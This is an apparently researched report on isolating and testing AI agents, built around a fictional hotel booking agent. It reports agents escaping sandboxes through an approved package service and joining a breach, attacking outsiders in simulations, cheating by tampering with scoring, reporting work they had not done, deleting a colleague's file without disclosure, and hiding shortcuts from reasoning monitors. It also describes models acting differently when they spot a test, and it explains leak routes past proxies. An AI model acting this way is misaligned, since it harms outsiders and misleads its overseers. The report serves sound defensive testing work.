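Under UK AISI's guidance, testers choose the machine, the network access and the model's tools separately. They can block all outside connections, allow only approved addresses, or leave the connection open and log the traffic.

With no outside connection, the agent can reach only what the tester has placed in the sandbox. This setting is the easiest to check because any successful outside connection is a fault. Inspect uses it by default when the tester supplies no network configuration. The tester can easily lose this default, for instance by writing a configuration file to set up several connected containers. That file completely replaces Inspect's settings, and Docker, which runs the containers, gives them internet access unless the file disables it.

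The hotel test is such a case because it needs a web server, a database, a mail server and a payment service that can connect to one another. The tester should put them on an internal network, which carries traffic between the containers but has no route out. Forgetting the line that makes the network internal would put the agent on the internet without any error message, much as the testers at Irregular did by mistake.

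An approved list lets the agent reach certain outside addresses, such as the public registry that hosts the hotel's software packages. Hawk's stricter setting accepts only exact names, so approving a website does not approve every other address the same company runs. Traffic usually goes through a proxy that by default lets an agent fetch information but not upload files. For example, an agent can copy a project from GitHub but cannot publish changes there.

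These limits help, but information can still leak. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that an agent restricted to certain types of request can still put information in a request's address. An agent could ask the registry for a package whose name was a guest's card number, and the registry would receive the number even though no such package exists. The tester also relies on every approved service being secure and unable to forward traffic. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use.

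An open but logged connection lets the agent reach any website while the tester keeps a record. It suits tests of how agents behave on the live web, which a tester cannot fully copy. In one Hawk configuration, a proxy records the destination and amount of data for every connection. In others, the agent has full internet access without a proxy, so there is no proxy log. Even a perfect log won't stop the hotel agent from charging a real guest twice, though it will show afterwards when that happened.

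A virtual machine stops the agent from taking over the host, but it does not stop the agent from doing harm through a network connection that the tester has deliberately left open. With ordinary internet access and a working password for a mail service, the hotel agent could cancel every guest's stay by email without exploiting any flaw in the virtual machine.

gVisor's developers make the same point about their own product. In gVisor's *Security Model*, they explain that an attacker has no need to break out of a container if it can reach a vulnerable service over the network, and conclude that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". They leave it to the user to set network rules around each container.

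An ordinary container with no network is also weak protection if its host is online. The hotel agent would share a kernel with the host, and if it took over that kernel, it would get the host's connection too. A tester therefore needs both a strongly isolated machine and a closed network. The network deserves attention first, because an agent needs no skill to use an open connection.

### Passwords and keys

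Real passwords are safest outside the sandbox. In Hawk, the runner holds a short-lived pass for reaching the model. The sandbox contains neither the address of the service that accepts the pass nor the provider's key, and Hawk rejects any test configuration that includes such a key.

An agent sometimes needs to use a service that requires a key, such as a private code repository. Hawk's proxy can add the key to an approved request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent gets the result without having the key. Docker does something similar for the keys that coding agents need. METR describes a weakness in this method. Some web pages repeat the details of a request in their reply, which would reveal the key to the agent, so the tester has to approve individual pages with this in mind.

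Copied code is another common source of leaks. Programmers often keep passwords in a settings file next to the code, so copying the folder copies the passwords too. In one of Docker's modes, the agent works on its own copy and can't change the original, but it can still read everything in the original folder, including any passwords.

For the hotel, the tester should search the code for real passwords and replace them with invented ones that work only inside the sandbox. The agent will need the database password to do its job, but if it copies an invented one into a note or tries it on another system, it does no harm. Several of the agents in the 2026 incidents got into real systems with login details left in public, so it is reasonable to assume that an agent will find and use any real passwords left in the code.

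### Records and the means of stopping a run

Testers need a record of each command and its result, and of the model's written reasoning where the developer makes it available. The runner can keep this record outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. Inspect also logs when each command starts and ends, which helps testers find commands that never finished.

Such records can have gaps. If a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last part by default and still report success. If an agent's command printed the whole guest list and then enough filler, the record would contain only filler. METR warns that the log from Hawk's proxy may also lose entries, although the proxy would still enforce its rules.

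More complete records can slow the test down. On two of Hawk's Kata networks, each new program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. METR measured the effect on half a processor, where a loop started about 35 programs a second, one after another, with this recording and about 410 without it. The difference shrank when many loops ran at once. A test of the hotel's software might start hundreds of small programs, so the tester should allow for the delay when setting a time limit.

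The copied services also produce records that the tester can check against the agent's report. After a successful repair, the payment service should show one charge for each booking, and the mail server should show one confirmation. If the agent reports success but the payment service shows two charges for one booking, the tester can tell that the report is wrong.

The controls for stopping a run also belong outside the sandbox. Limits on memory and processor time stop an agent from using up the host's resources. Hawk has one command that ends a run in an orderly way and another that removes it at once. Inspect lets testers keep the sandbox so they can examine what the agent did.

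METR recommends adding human approval for high-risk runs. A person sees each command before it executes and can reject it or end the run. METR calls isolation the network boundary and approval the action boundary. Approval is slow, and a person who has approved hundreds of commands may read the next one less carefully. In the hotel test, the tester could require approval only for commands that send email, charge cards or delete bookings. In an offline sandbox those actions are harmless, so the approvals would mainly show the tester what the agent was about to do.

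### Local copies and simulated services

The hotel's booking system would not start without an internet connection. Like most software, it depends on other people's packages, which normally have to be downloaded during installation. It also needs responses from a mail server and a payment company. If the packages and services are unavailable, the agent will spend its time on missing downloads and failed connections, and the tester will learn little about whether it can repair the fault. A task that can't be finished also gives the agent a reason to look for a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI found in July.

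The tester therefore has to collect the software beforehand. Inspect has an option for machines that cannot download anything. With this option on, Inspect checks at the start that every container image (the saved package of files from which a container starts) is already on the machine, and stops with an error if one is missing. The tester may also need to download some of Inspect's own helper programs while the machine is still online.

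Copies should have fixed versions. A label such as "version 3.12" can point to different contents next month, after its publisher releases an update. Without a fixed version, two models might take the same hotel test with different software, and their results would not be comparable. UK AISI recommends identifying an image by a digest, a long number calculated from its contents, if the tester wants to decide when it changes. However, the tester then has to install security updates by hand.

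It is hard to know which packages to copy. Those that the hotel's current software needs are known, but the agent may need others for its repair, such as a tool for simulating many customers at once. A large local store, which must also be offline, allows more solutions but takes more disk space and work. The tester should tell the agent which packages are available so that it doesn't waste hours on one that isn't there.

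Email is fairly easy to simulate. A local mail server can accept every message and save it where the tester can read it, without delivering it. The booking system gets the same reply a real server would give, so the agent can test its repair in the normal way.

A payment service takes more care. Payment companies usually offer a test mode that moves no money, but it runs on their own websites, which an offline sandbox cannot reach. The tester has to write a substitute that accepts invented card numbers, approves some payments, declines others and handles refunds. The substitute also has to match the real service in whatever the fault depends on, such as response time. The hotel sells a room twice when two payments arrive together, and a substitute that replies instantly may never leave enough time for this to happen. The agent would then be looking for a fault that doesn't exist in its copy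 of the hotel's system, and might reasonably report that everything works.

Some websites are simple to reproduce for a test, and others are nearly impossible. A saved copy is enough for a manual that the agent only has to read, but a form that it has to fill in needs a working program behind it. The tester already has the hotel's own website, because it is part of the system under repair, but would need a substitute for a travel agency's site that sends bookings to the hotel.

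The fictional hotel also needs a domain name that no real business can own. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" for testing, so nobody can register "hotel.test". In Irregular's exercises, a reserved name would have pointed nowhere instead of at a real company. Reserved names are free, and testers should use one even when they are sure that the sandbox is offline.

| What the agent needs | Safe substitute | Check before the run |
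|---|---|---|
| The booking system's code | A copy inside the sandbox | Search the copy, including hidden settings files, for real passwords and keys |
| Software packages | A local store with fixed versions | Install the whole system from that store on a clean machine with no connection |
| The guest database | Invented guests, bookings and card numbers | Confirm that no real guest's data is in it and that the system uses this database |
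| Email | A local server that saves messages and delivers none | Send a message to an outside address the tester owns, and confirm that it appears only in the local store |
| A payment service | A local imitation that records charges | Try an approved payment, a declined one, a refund and two at the same moment |

The tester also has to decide how to mark the repair. A hidden test could send two bookings for the same room at once and count the charges. If the agent can read that test, it can write code that passes it and leave the real fault in place. Inspect and Hawk let the tester put hidden tests in a separate container with no network connection, not even to the hotel's other services. The runner can still reach that container and use it to mark the result.

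Building all this might take a few days for one hotel, with most of that time spent on the payment service. Testing an agent on a bank's network, or on a hundred different businesses, would take much more work. The developer can reuse the mail server and much of the package store, but each new business needs its own database and has its own awkward details. Improving the isolation also won't show whether an agent behaves in the copy as it would in a real hotel.

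### Final checks

In the stricter setting, Hawk will not start a test unless it can apply all of its controls. But it can't check whether the tester approved the right addresses, and METR says that Hawk does not yet search for escape routes or validate the configuration automatically before a cybersecurity test. METR tells testers to read the final network settings themselves before a sensitive run, because the settings the system applies can differ from what they wrote in the original file.

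METR also recommends starting with one small run. For the hotel, the tester should first log in to every container and try to reach several outside addresses, both by name and by number. All the attempts should fail. Both kinds are needed because a sandbox that cannot look up names may still be able to connect to a numerical address. The tester should then try every tool that the model will have, since these checks would not detect a search tool that runs outside the sandbox.

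Next, someone should repair the booking system by hand, using only what is in the sandbox. This takes an hour or two and shows that the fault occurs in the copy, that the packages are sufficient and that the hidden test passes a correct repair. The tester then resets the sandbox and starts the agent. If the configuration changes later, even just to add a bigger disk, the tester has to repeat the connection checks.

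## What can a test in isolation show?

The more completely a tester isolates a sandbox from the outside world, the less it resembles the place where the agent will work. In a real hotel, the booking agent would have to handle guests who change their minds, payment outages and a travel agency's recently redesigned website. The offline copy contains only what the tester thought to include. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this a dilemma in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, because rebuilding the outside world exactly can be infeasible, but running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast.

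*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (March 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous, for instance through harmless goals or exercises like capture-the-flag. But Claude and Gemini broke into real companies during capture-the-flag exercises, so the format is safe only if the agents have no internet connection.

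### What an offline test measures well

Offline tests are good at measuring abilities because one success shows that a model can do something. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a practice company network with no planted weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A difference that large on the same network shows, without advanced statistics, which models are more capable. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions that customers use.

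Isolation can also make ability scores more accurate. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have an ability when it has really exploited a flaw in the task. NIST, the US standards agency, calls one form of this "solution contamination", where the agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run for cheating. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, which an offline agent can't do. Others read the answers from the test's own files, which would still be possible in isolation. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, and the remaining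 cheating shifted from web searches towards the test's infrastructure.

An offline test also lets the tester give every model the same temptation. In the hotel's case, this could be an unprotected file of card numbers or a fault that nobody can repair with the tools provided. Runs on the live internet always differ slightly, but in a sandbox the tester can reset everything, change one detail and run the test again, as Anthropic did when it altered the evidence that Mythos 5 saw.

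Watching a model act is more informative than asking what it would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI replayed its own July incident with Mythos 5 using simulated services. Six of seven models often went ahead with an attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. Interviews alone would have made those models look safer than they were.

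All of this assumes the sandbox works properly. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox that gave agents wrong results without any error message. If an agent misspelled a field name in a filter, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the entire database. The researchers invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. The results had looked like genuine agent behaviour until they found the faults.

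### What it measures badly

A copied website stays as it was on the day someone copied it, and a simulated service has only the faults its builder gave it. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real smart homes. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but a camera in the real homes caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second, which checks made after the lights had settled missed. Similarly, a test in an offline hotel could find the accounts correct at the end of the day and miss a double charge that the real payment company would have reversed an hour later, after the guest's rent payment had bounced.

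Simulated people also don't behave exactly like real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the shopper. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated shoppers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. Testers can only write requests they have thought of, and a real guest might make one they haven't, such as asking the hotel's agent to hide a booking from a spouse.

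Other people's agents are even harder to imitate. If the hotel's agent negotiates with travel agencies' agents, it may meet any number of them, all built by strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in such open settings evidence from past behaviour can become outdated, and that testers have to rely more on measuring abilities. A tester can build a stand-in, but *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) argues that the result applies only to that stand-in until evidence from real participants or other stand-ins supports a broader claim.

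Short tests miss behavior that emerges over long use. The note-sharing among OpenAI's agents developed over weeks, and an afternoon's test would have shown little of it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that longer, more gradual simulations gave Claude Opus 4.8 more opportunity to report work it had not done and to skip required approvals.

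A tester cannot simply add a safety margin to make up for missing realism, because an unrealistic test can either understate or overstate unsafe conduct. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds consistently higher rates of unsafe conduct in more realistic tests than in less realistic tests of similar risks. But Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the researchers made the environment more realistic and gave the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. The reduction in nudges may explain much of that fall.

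### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may change how it acts. The clues are often mundane. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated space habitat noticed equipment readings of zero, placeholder names for the crew and clocks that had started with the simulation. After the researchers corrected these details, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected one. An offline sandbox adds another clue, because few real workplaces are entirely offline.

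A model's suspicion that it is in a test can bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks its targets are fake and expects no harm to anyone. Mythos 5 gave the latter reason for attacking a real person in the UK AISI incident.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

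That study follows one from 2025 by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 records and nine models. Their best scores for spotting tests were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model in 2025 still did worse than a simple human baseline. Both studies asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during ordinary work. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves.

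Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison with OpenAI's own data. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Most tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers then took real conversations, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. The model classified these simulations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

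There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers intervened to remove this awareness, the models misbehaved more.

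The UK AISI investigation shows how hard it is to measure progress when models can recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, against 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. They may have become better behaved or just better at spotting the test, and the researchers could not separate the two. GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

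Testers are trying to make simulations more convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models pairs of records, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. A perfect simulation would be picked half the time. Standard simulations were picked between 1 and 14 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the simulator revised each step after criticism from a copy of the model under test, the figure rose to between 6 and 26 per cent. The revisions also changed the misconduct that appeared. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work.

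Williams and colleagues got much closer. They simulated the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, and a model that had to pick the real session from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. So in their most convincing simulation, the simulator could read from the outside world, although the agent could not act on it.

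### How much a clean record proves

The hotel's agent could complete 300 test runs without a serious failure and still be unsafe. An agent that fails seriously in one task in a hundred, on average, has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in one run is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably possible after n runs without a failure, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p. For small rates, the answer is close to 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty.

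| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 per cent | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a developer with only 300 clean runs can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million tasks. If each run takes an hour, three million runs would take a thousand sandboxes about four months, and a single failure in that time would raise the bound. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

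Even these bounds are too low if the runs are not independent. If a tester runs each of 100 scenarios three times, and the agent's conduct depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Runs can also affect one another directly, as OpenAI's did.

Unrepresentative runs are a worse problem, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose one in fifty real requests to the hotel is of a kind the tester left out, and the agent fails at half of those. It will then fail at 1 per cent of all requests, and three million clean runs in the sandbox would not reveal it. Nor would they reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The calculation gives an upper limit for the failure rate only in situations like those in the test, so the tester needs separate evidence that real work is like them.

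A clean record also depends on what counts as a failure and whether the tester notices it. If the software that reviews the runs catches only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. In the UK AISI exercises, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on an outsider. But when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

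Most published failure rates are far from zero. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which each one cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

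Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8 per cent. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. The test scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

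The rates are a fair guide to which models cheat more on tasks of this kind. A gap as wide as that between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is very unlikely to be chance, but small gaps are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so Gemini 4 Neon may not be much worse. The developer's name is not a reliable guide to a model's rate, since Google's models are spread over most of the scale.

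An average can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, the same as an agent that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the first agent, while another company could use it without trouble, so both should read the results for each scenario.

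An agent's cheating rate in a test does not predict how often it will cheat at other work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in UK AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. Even on a single set of tasks, the measured rate depends on who is counting and how. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its records from the hacking test Cybench. Among successful runs, another study found it in 3.4 per cent and his own audit found it in 37.1 per cent.

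The rates also don't measure danger. A run in which the agent peeks at an answer counts the same as one in which it deletes a colleague's work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the claim in its title, which is plausible. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find test answers, and Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But nobody has shown how to convert a cheating rate into the probability of a break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is good news about routine work, but the model could still have rare, serious failures that a few hundred runs would miss.

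Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### Testing in stages

The main reply to all these limits is that an offline test is only the first of several. Hassabis's "first" suggests as much. The agent starts with no outside connection, moves on to simulated services and then gets limited access to real ones under supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the general idea, asking for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. It leaves the details open. For the hotel's agent, the stages might look like this:

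| Stage | What the agent can reach | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The hotel's code and invented guest records | Testers know what the agent can do and can explain every attempt to get around a limit |
| Simulated services | Imitation payments, email, guests and other agents, still with no outside connection | The upper bound on serious failures is low enough for the next stage, and signs that the setting is real do not make conduct worse |
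| Limited supervised access | One real hotel's bookings, first to read and then to change with a person's approval | Failures are about as frequent as the second stage predicted |

The offline stage is mainly meant to measure abilities, so it doesn't have to be realistic. If the agent turns out to be good at breaking into networks, the testers know to use stronger barriers and more runs in the later stages.

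UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release belongs to the second stage. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another AI model simulated everything the agent could reach, so its attacks harmed nobody. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It usually said that the results were fabricated, so the test can't show how often it would attack real targets. But the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation, which is reason enough to hold a model back for more work, even when the simulation can't justify releasing it.

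The second stage also doesn't need three million clean runs, because its bound on the failure rate only has to be low enough for the next stage. If the real hotel gives the agent 300 tasks, and a clerk approves every charge and cancellation, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about three bad proposals for the clerk to reject. An agent that could charge cards without approval would need a much lower bound. When there is too little evidence to decide, Zhan and colleagues' system can abstain, which is a sensible third option besides passing the agent or escalating the case.

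In the third stage, the testers can find out whether their simulation was accurate. Williams and colleagues did this with released models by recording their forecasts and then measuring the same misconduct in real use. Most forecasts for OpenAI's models were within about two to five times the real rate. The worst was for GPT-5.4 using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real settings. If a forecast for the hotel is that far off, the testers should return the agent to the second stage while they find out what their simulation lacks.

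Real access brings back some of the danger that isolation removed, so this stage is only as safe as its supervision, as Anthropic recognised when it suspended live internet access in October. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so the clerk should not be the only protection. The hotel can also cap refunds, give the agent a password that opens only the booking system, and back up its bookings every night.

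## Why ask for both alignment and containment?

An offline sandbox protects outsiders only until someone lets the agent out. A hotel that wants an agent to handle its bookings must eventually let it out, and outsiders' protection then depends partly on what the agent does with its access. OpenAI's statement on the July breach, which WIRED quotes, called for both better alignment and stronger protection and monitoring during tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also treats the two separately, with "AI control" among the safeguards and an alignment assessment in the chapter on loss of control.

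### What each can do

Containment works whatever the agent is trying to do. If the hotel's agent can refund no more than 200 euros a day, the hotel can't lose more than that in refunds, whether the agent is cheating, confused or under an intruder's control. But the limit also blocks a proper refund of 900 euros for a cancelled wedding party. If the hotel raises the limit to make the agent more useful, the hotel could also lose more.

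A barrier also can't distinguish between good and bad uses of the access an agent has. A payment service would process a refund to a stranger who invented a complaint the same way as a refund to a guest who cancelled, but an aligned agent would refund only the guest.

Alignment also stays with the model on websites and computers where nobody has built a barrier, though anyone who holds a copy of the model itself may be able to retrain it. But tests can't yet show whether an agent is aligned reliably enough for a developer to depend on alignment alone. Live Science reports a similar view from one commentator, Hulme, who accepts that OpenAI's security failed in July but sees keeping more capable systems consistent with human values as the longer-term challenge.

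### Ten breaches in a million tasks

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful act in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the barrier fails to stop 1 of every 100 attempts. In a million tasks the agent makes about 1,000 attempts, of which about 10 get through. The general formula is

expected breaches = N × a × b

where N is the number of tasks, a is the share of tasks with a harmful attempt, and b is the share of attempts that the barrier fails to stop. All the numbers here are invented.

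| Case | Tasks with a harmful attempt | Attempts that get through | Expected breaches in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| No barrier | 1 in 1,000 | All | 1,000 |
| Worse-aligned agent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| More capable agent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| More capable and better-aligned agent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

A tenfold improvement in alignment protects outsiders as much as a tenfold improvement in the barrier, so a developer can start with whichever is easier. The agent in the last row misbehaves a tenth as often as the one in the starting example, but it is so much better at getting through the barrier that outsiders are no safer.

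Testers have to measure the barrier's failure rate on actual attempts to get past it. Ten breaches in a million tasks is a rate of 1 in 100,000, but this makes the barrier look better than it is, because the agent never tried to get past it in most of those tasks. If a tester multiplied that rate by an attempt rate of 1 in 1,000, they would count the agent's good behaviour twice. They would forecast one breach in a hundred million tasks, when the real rate is a thousand times higher.

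Ordinary work produces too few escape attempts to measure. To see 300 of them, the tester in this example would have to run about 300,000 tasks. Telling the agent to break out is quicker, with a second barrier around the first in case it succeeds. The agent must also be free to choose its own route. In a talk on 1 July, described by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj said the company put its agents in small virtual machines because he expected that an overzealous model might attack the kernel. The agents that reached Hugging Face that month first got out through the package service, which they had permission to use. A failure rate based only on attacks against the virtual machines would have missed that route.

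The failure rate usually rises as agents become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" (computing power used while a model works) and found a way to the open internet. An agent that can keep working gets more tries at getting out. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore count all of an agent's tries during one task as a single attempt, and give it as much time as it would have in real use.

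An agent's skill matters as well as its patience. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says that the agent stood out for combining several weaknesses and carrying on into a live system, though it invented no wholly new method of hacking. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calls OpenAI's kind of testing "totally normal". He thinks the difference was that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Developers therefore have to measure the failure rate again for each new model. The damage from each breach can also grow, as Hassabis warned in Dublin.

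Ten breaches is also only an average. Suppose a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets every attempt through, and otherwise never fails. The expected number of breaches in a million tasks is still 10, but 99 developers in 100 would see none and the other would see 1,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That looks more like a single flaw letting many attempts through than like separate accidents.

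The formula also leaves out harm that an agent does through authorised access. If 200 of the 1,000 attempts use access that the hotel gave the agent for its job, the barrier stops none of those and 99 per cent of the other 800. That leaves 208 harmful acts. Better barriers could prevent only 8 of them, but better alignment would also reduce the other 200.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

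The day before Hassabis spoke, Google published an example of how training can make a model look better aligned than it is. During training, software scores a model's work, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Models sometimes find shortcuts, such as code that recognises the scoring test and returns the expected answer without doing the task. The shortcut is often explicit in the model's written reasoning, which helps people catch it.

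Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's report. The 61 per cent is a fall in how often the reasoning contained words related to cheating. Over the same period, features of the finished work that usually go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, though someone who read only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by that much, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112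 to about 459.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer covered the reasoning. Talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. This was a small run that didn't feed into any product, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, though, because the penalty lowered the model's score when it mentioned a shortcut, while it could still score well by taking one without mentioning it.

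Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The result also means that better-looking conduct is weak evidence of alignment, especially when the developer judges the model by the same signs it used in training. Google could still find shortcuts the model doesn't mention by examining the finished work, but that is harder when the work is a long report or a business decision with no clear right answer. A cap on refunds works the same whether or not the agent mentions what it is doing.

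### Laboratory biosafety levels

Hassabis suggested that AI developers borrow safety practices from biology and the nuclear sector. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* is the standard international guide for laboratories that handle germs. Its third edition, from 2004, set out four levels:

| Level | Typical work | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes unlikely to cause disease | Good technique on an open bench |
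| 2 | Many routine hospital samples | Protective clothing, and safety cabinets for work that may release droplets |
| 3 | Growing germs such as tuberculosis | Restricted entry and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Viruses such as Ebola | Airlocks, sealed cabinets or full suits, treatment of all air and waste, and nobody working alone |

Matching protection to the hazard makes as much sense for AI agents as for laboratories, because few developers would accept the strictest isolation for a model that sorts email. Giving each model a fixed level would repeat an approach that the fourth edition of the WHO's biosafety manual, from 2020, moved away from because many readers had assumed that the type of germ alone determined the type of laboratory. The risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. A technician who looks at a sputum sample under a microscope needs less protection from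 tuberculosis than one who grows the bacteria in bulk.

The same is true of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol is much less dangerous when it is answering a customer's question with its safeguards on than when its safeguards are off and it has been told to attack something. A sensible scheme would therefore set the level for each test based on the model, its tools, its instructions and how long it may run.

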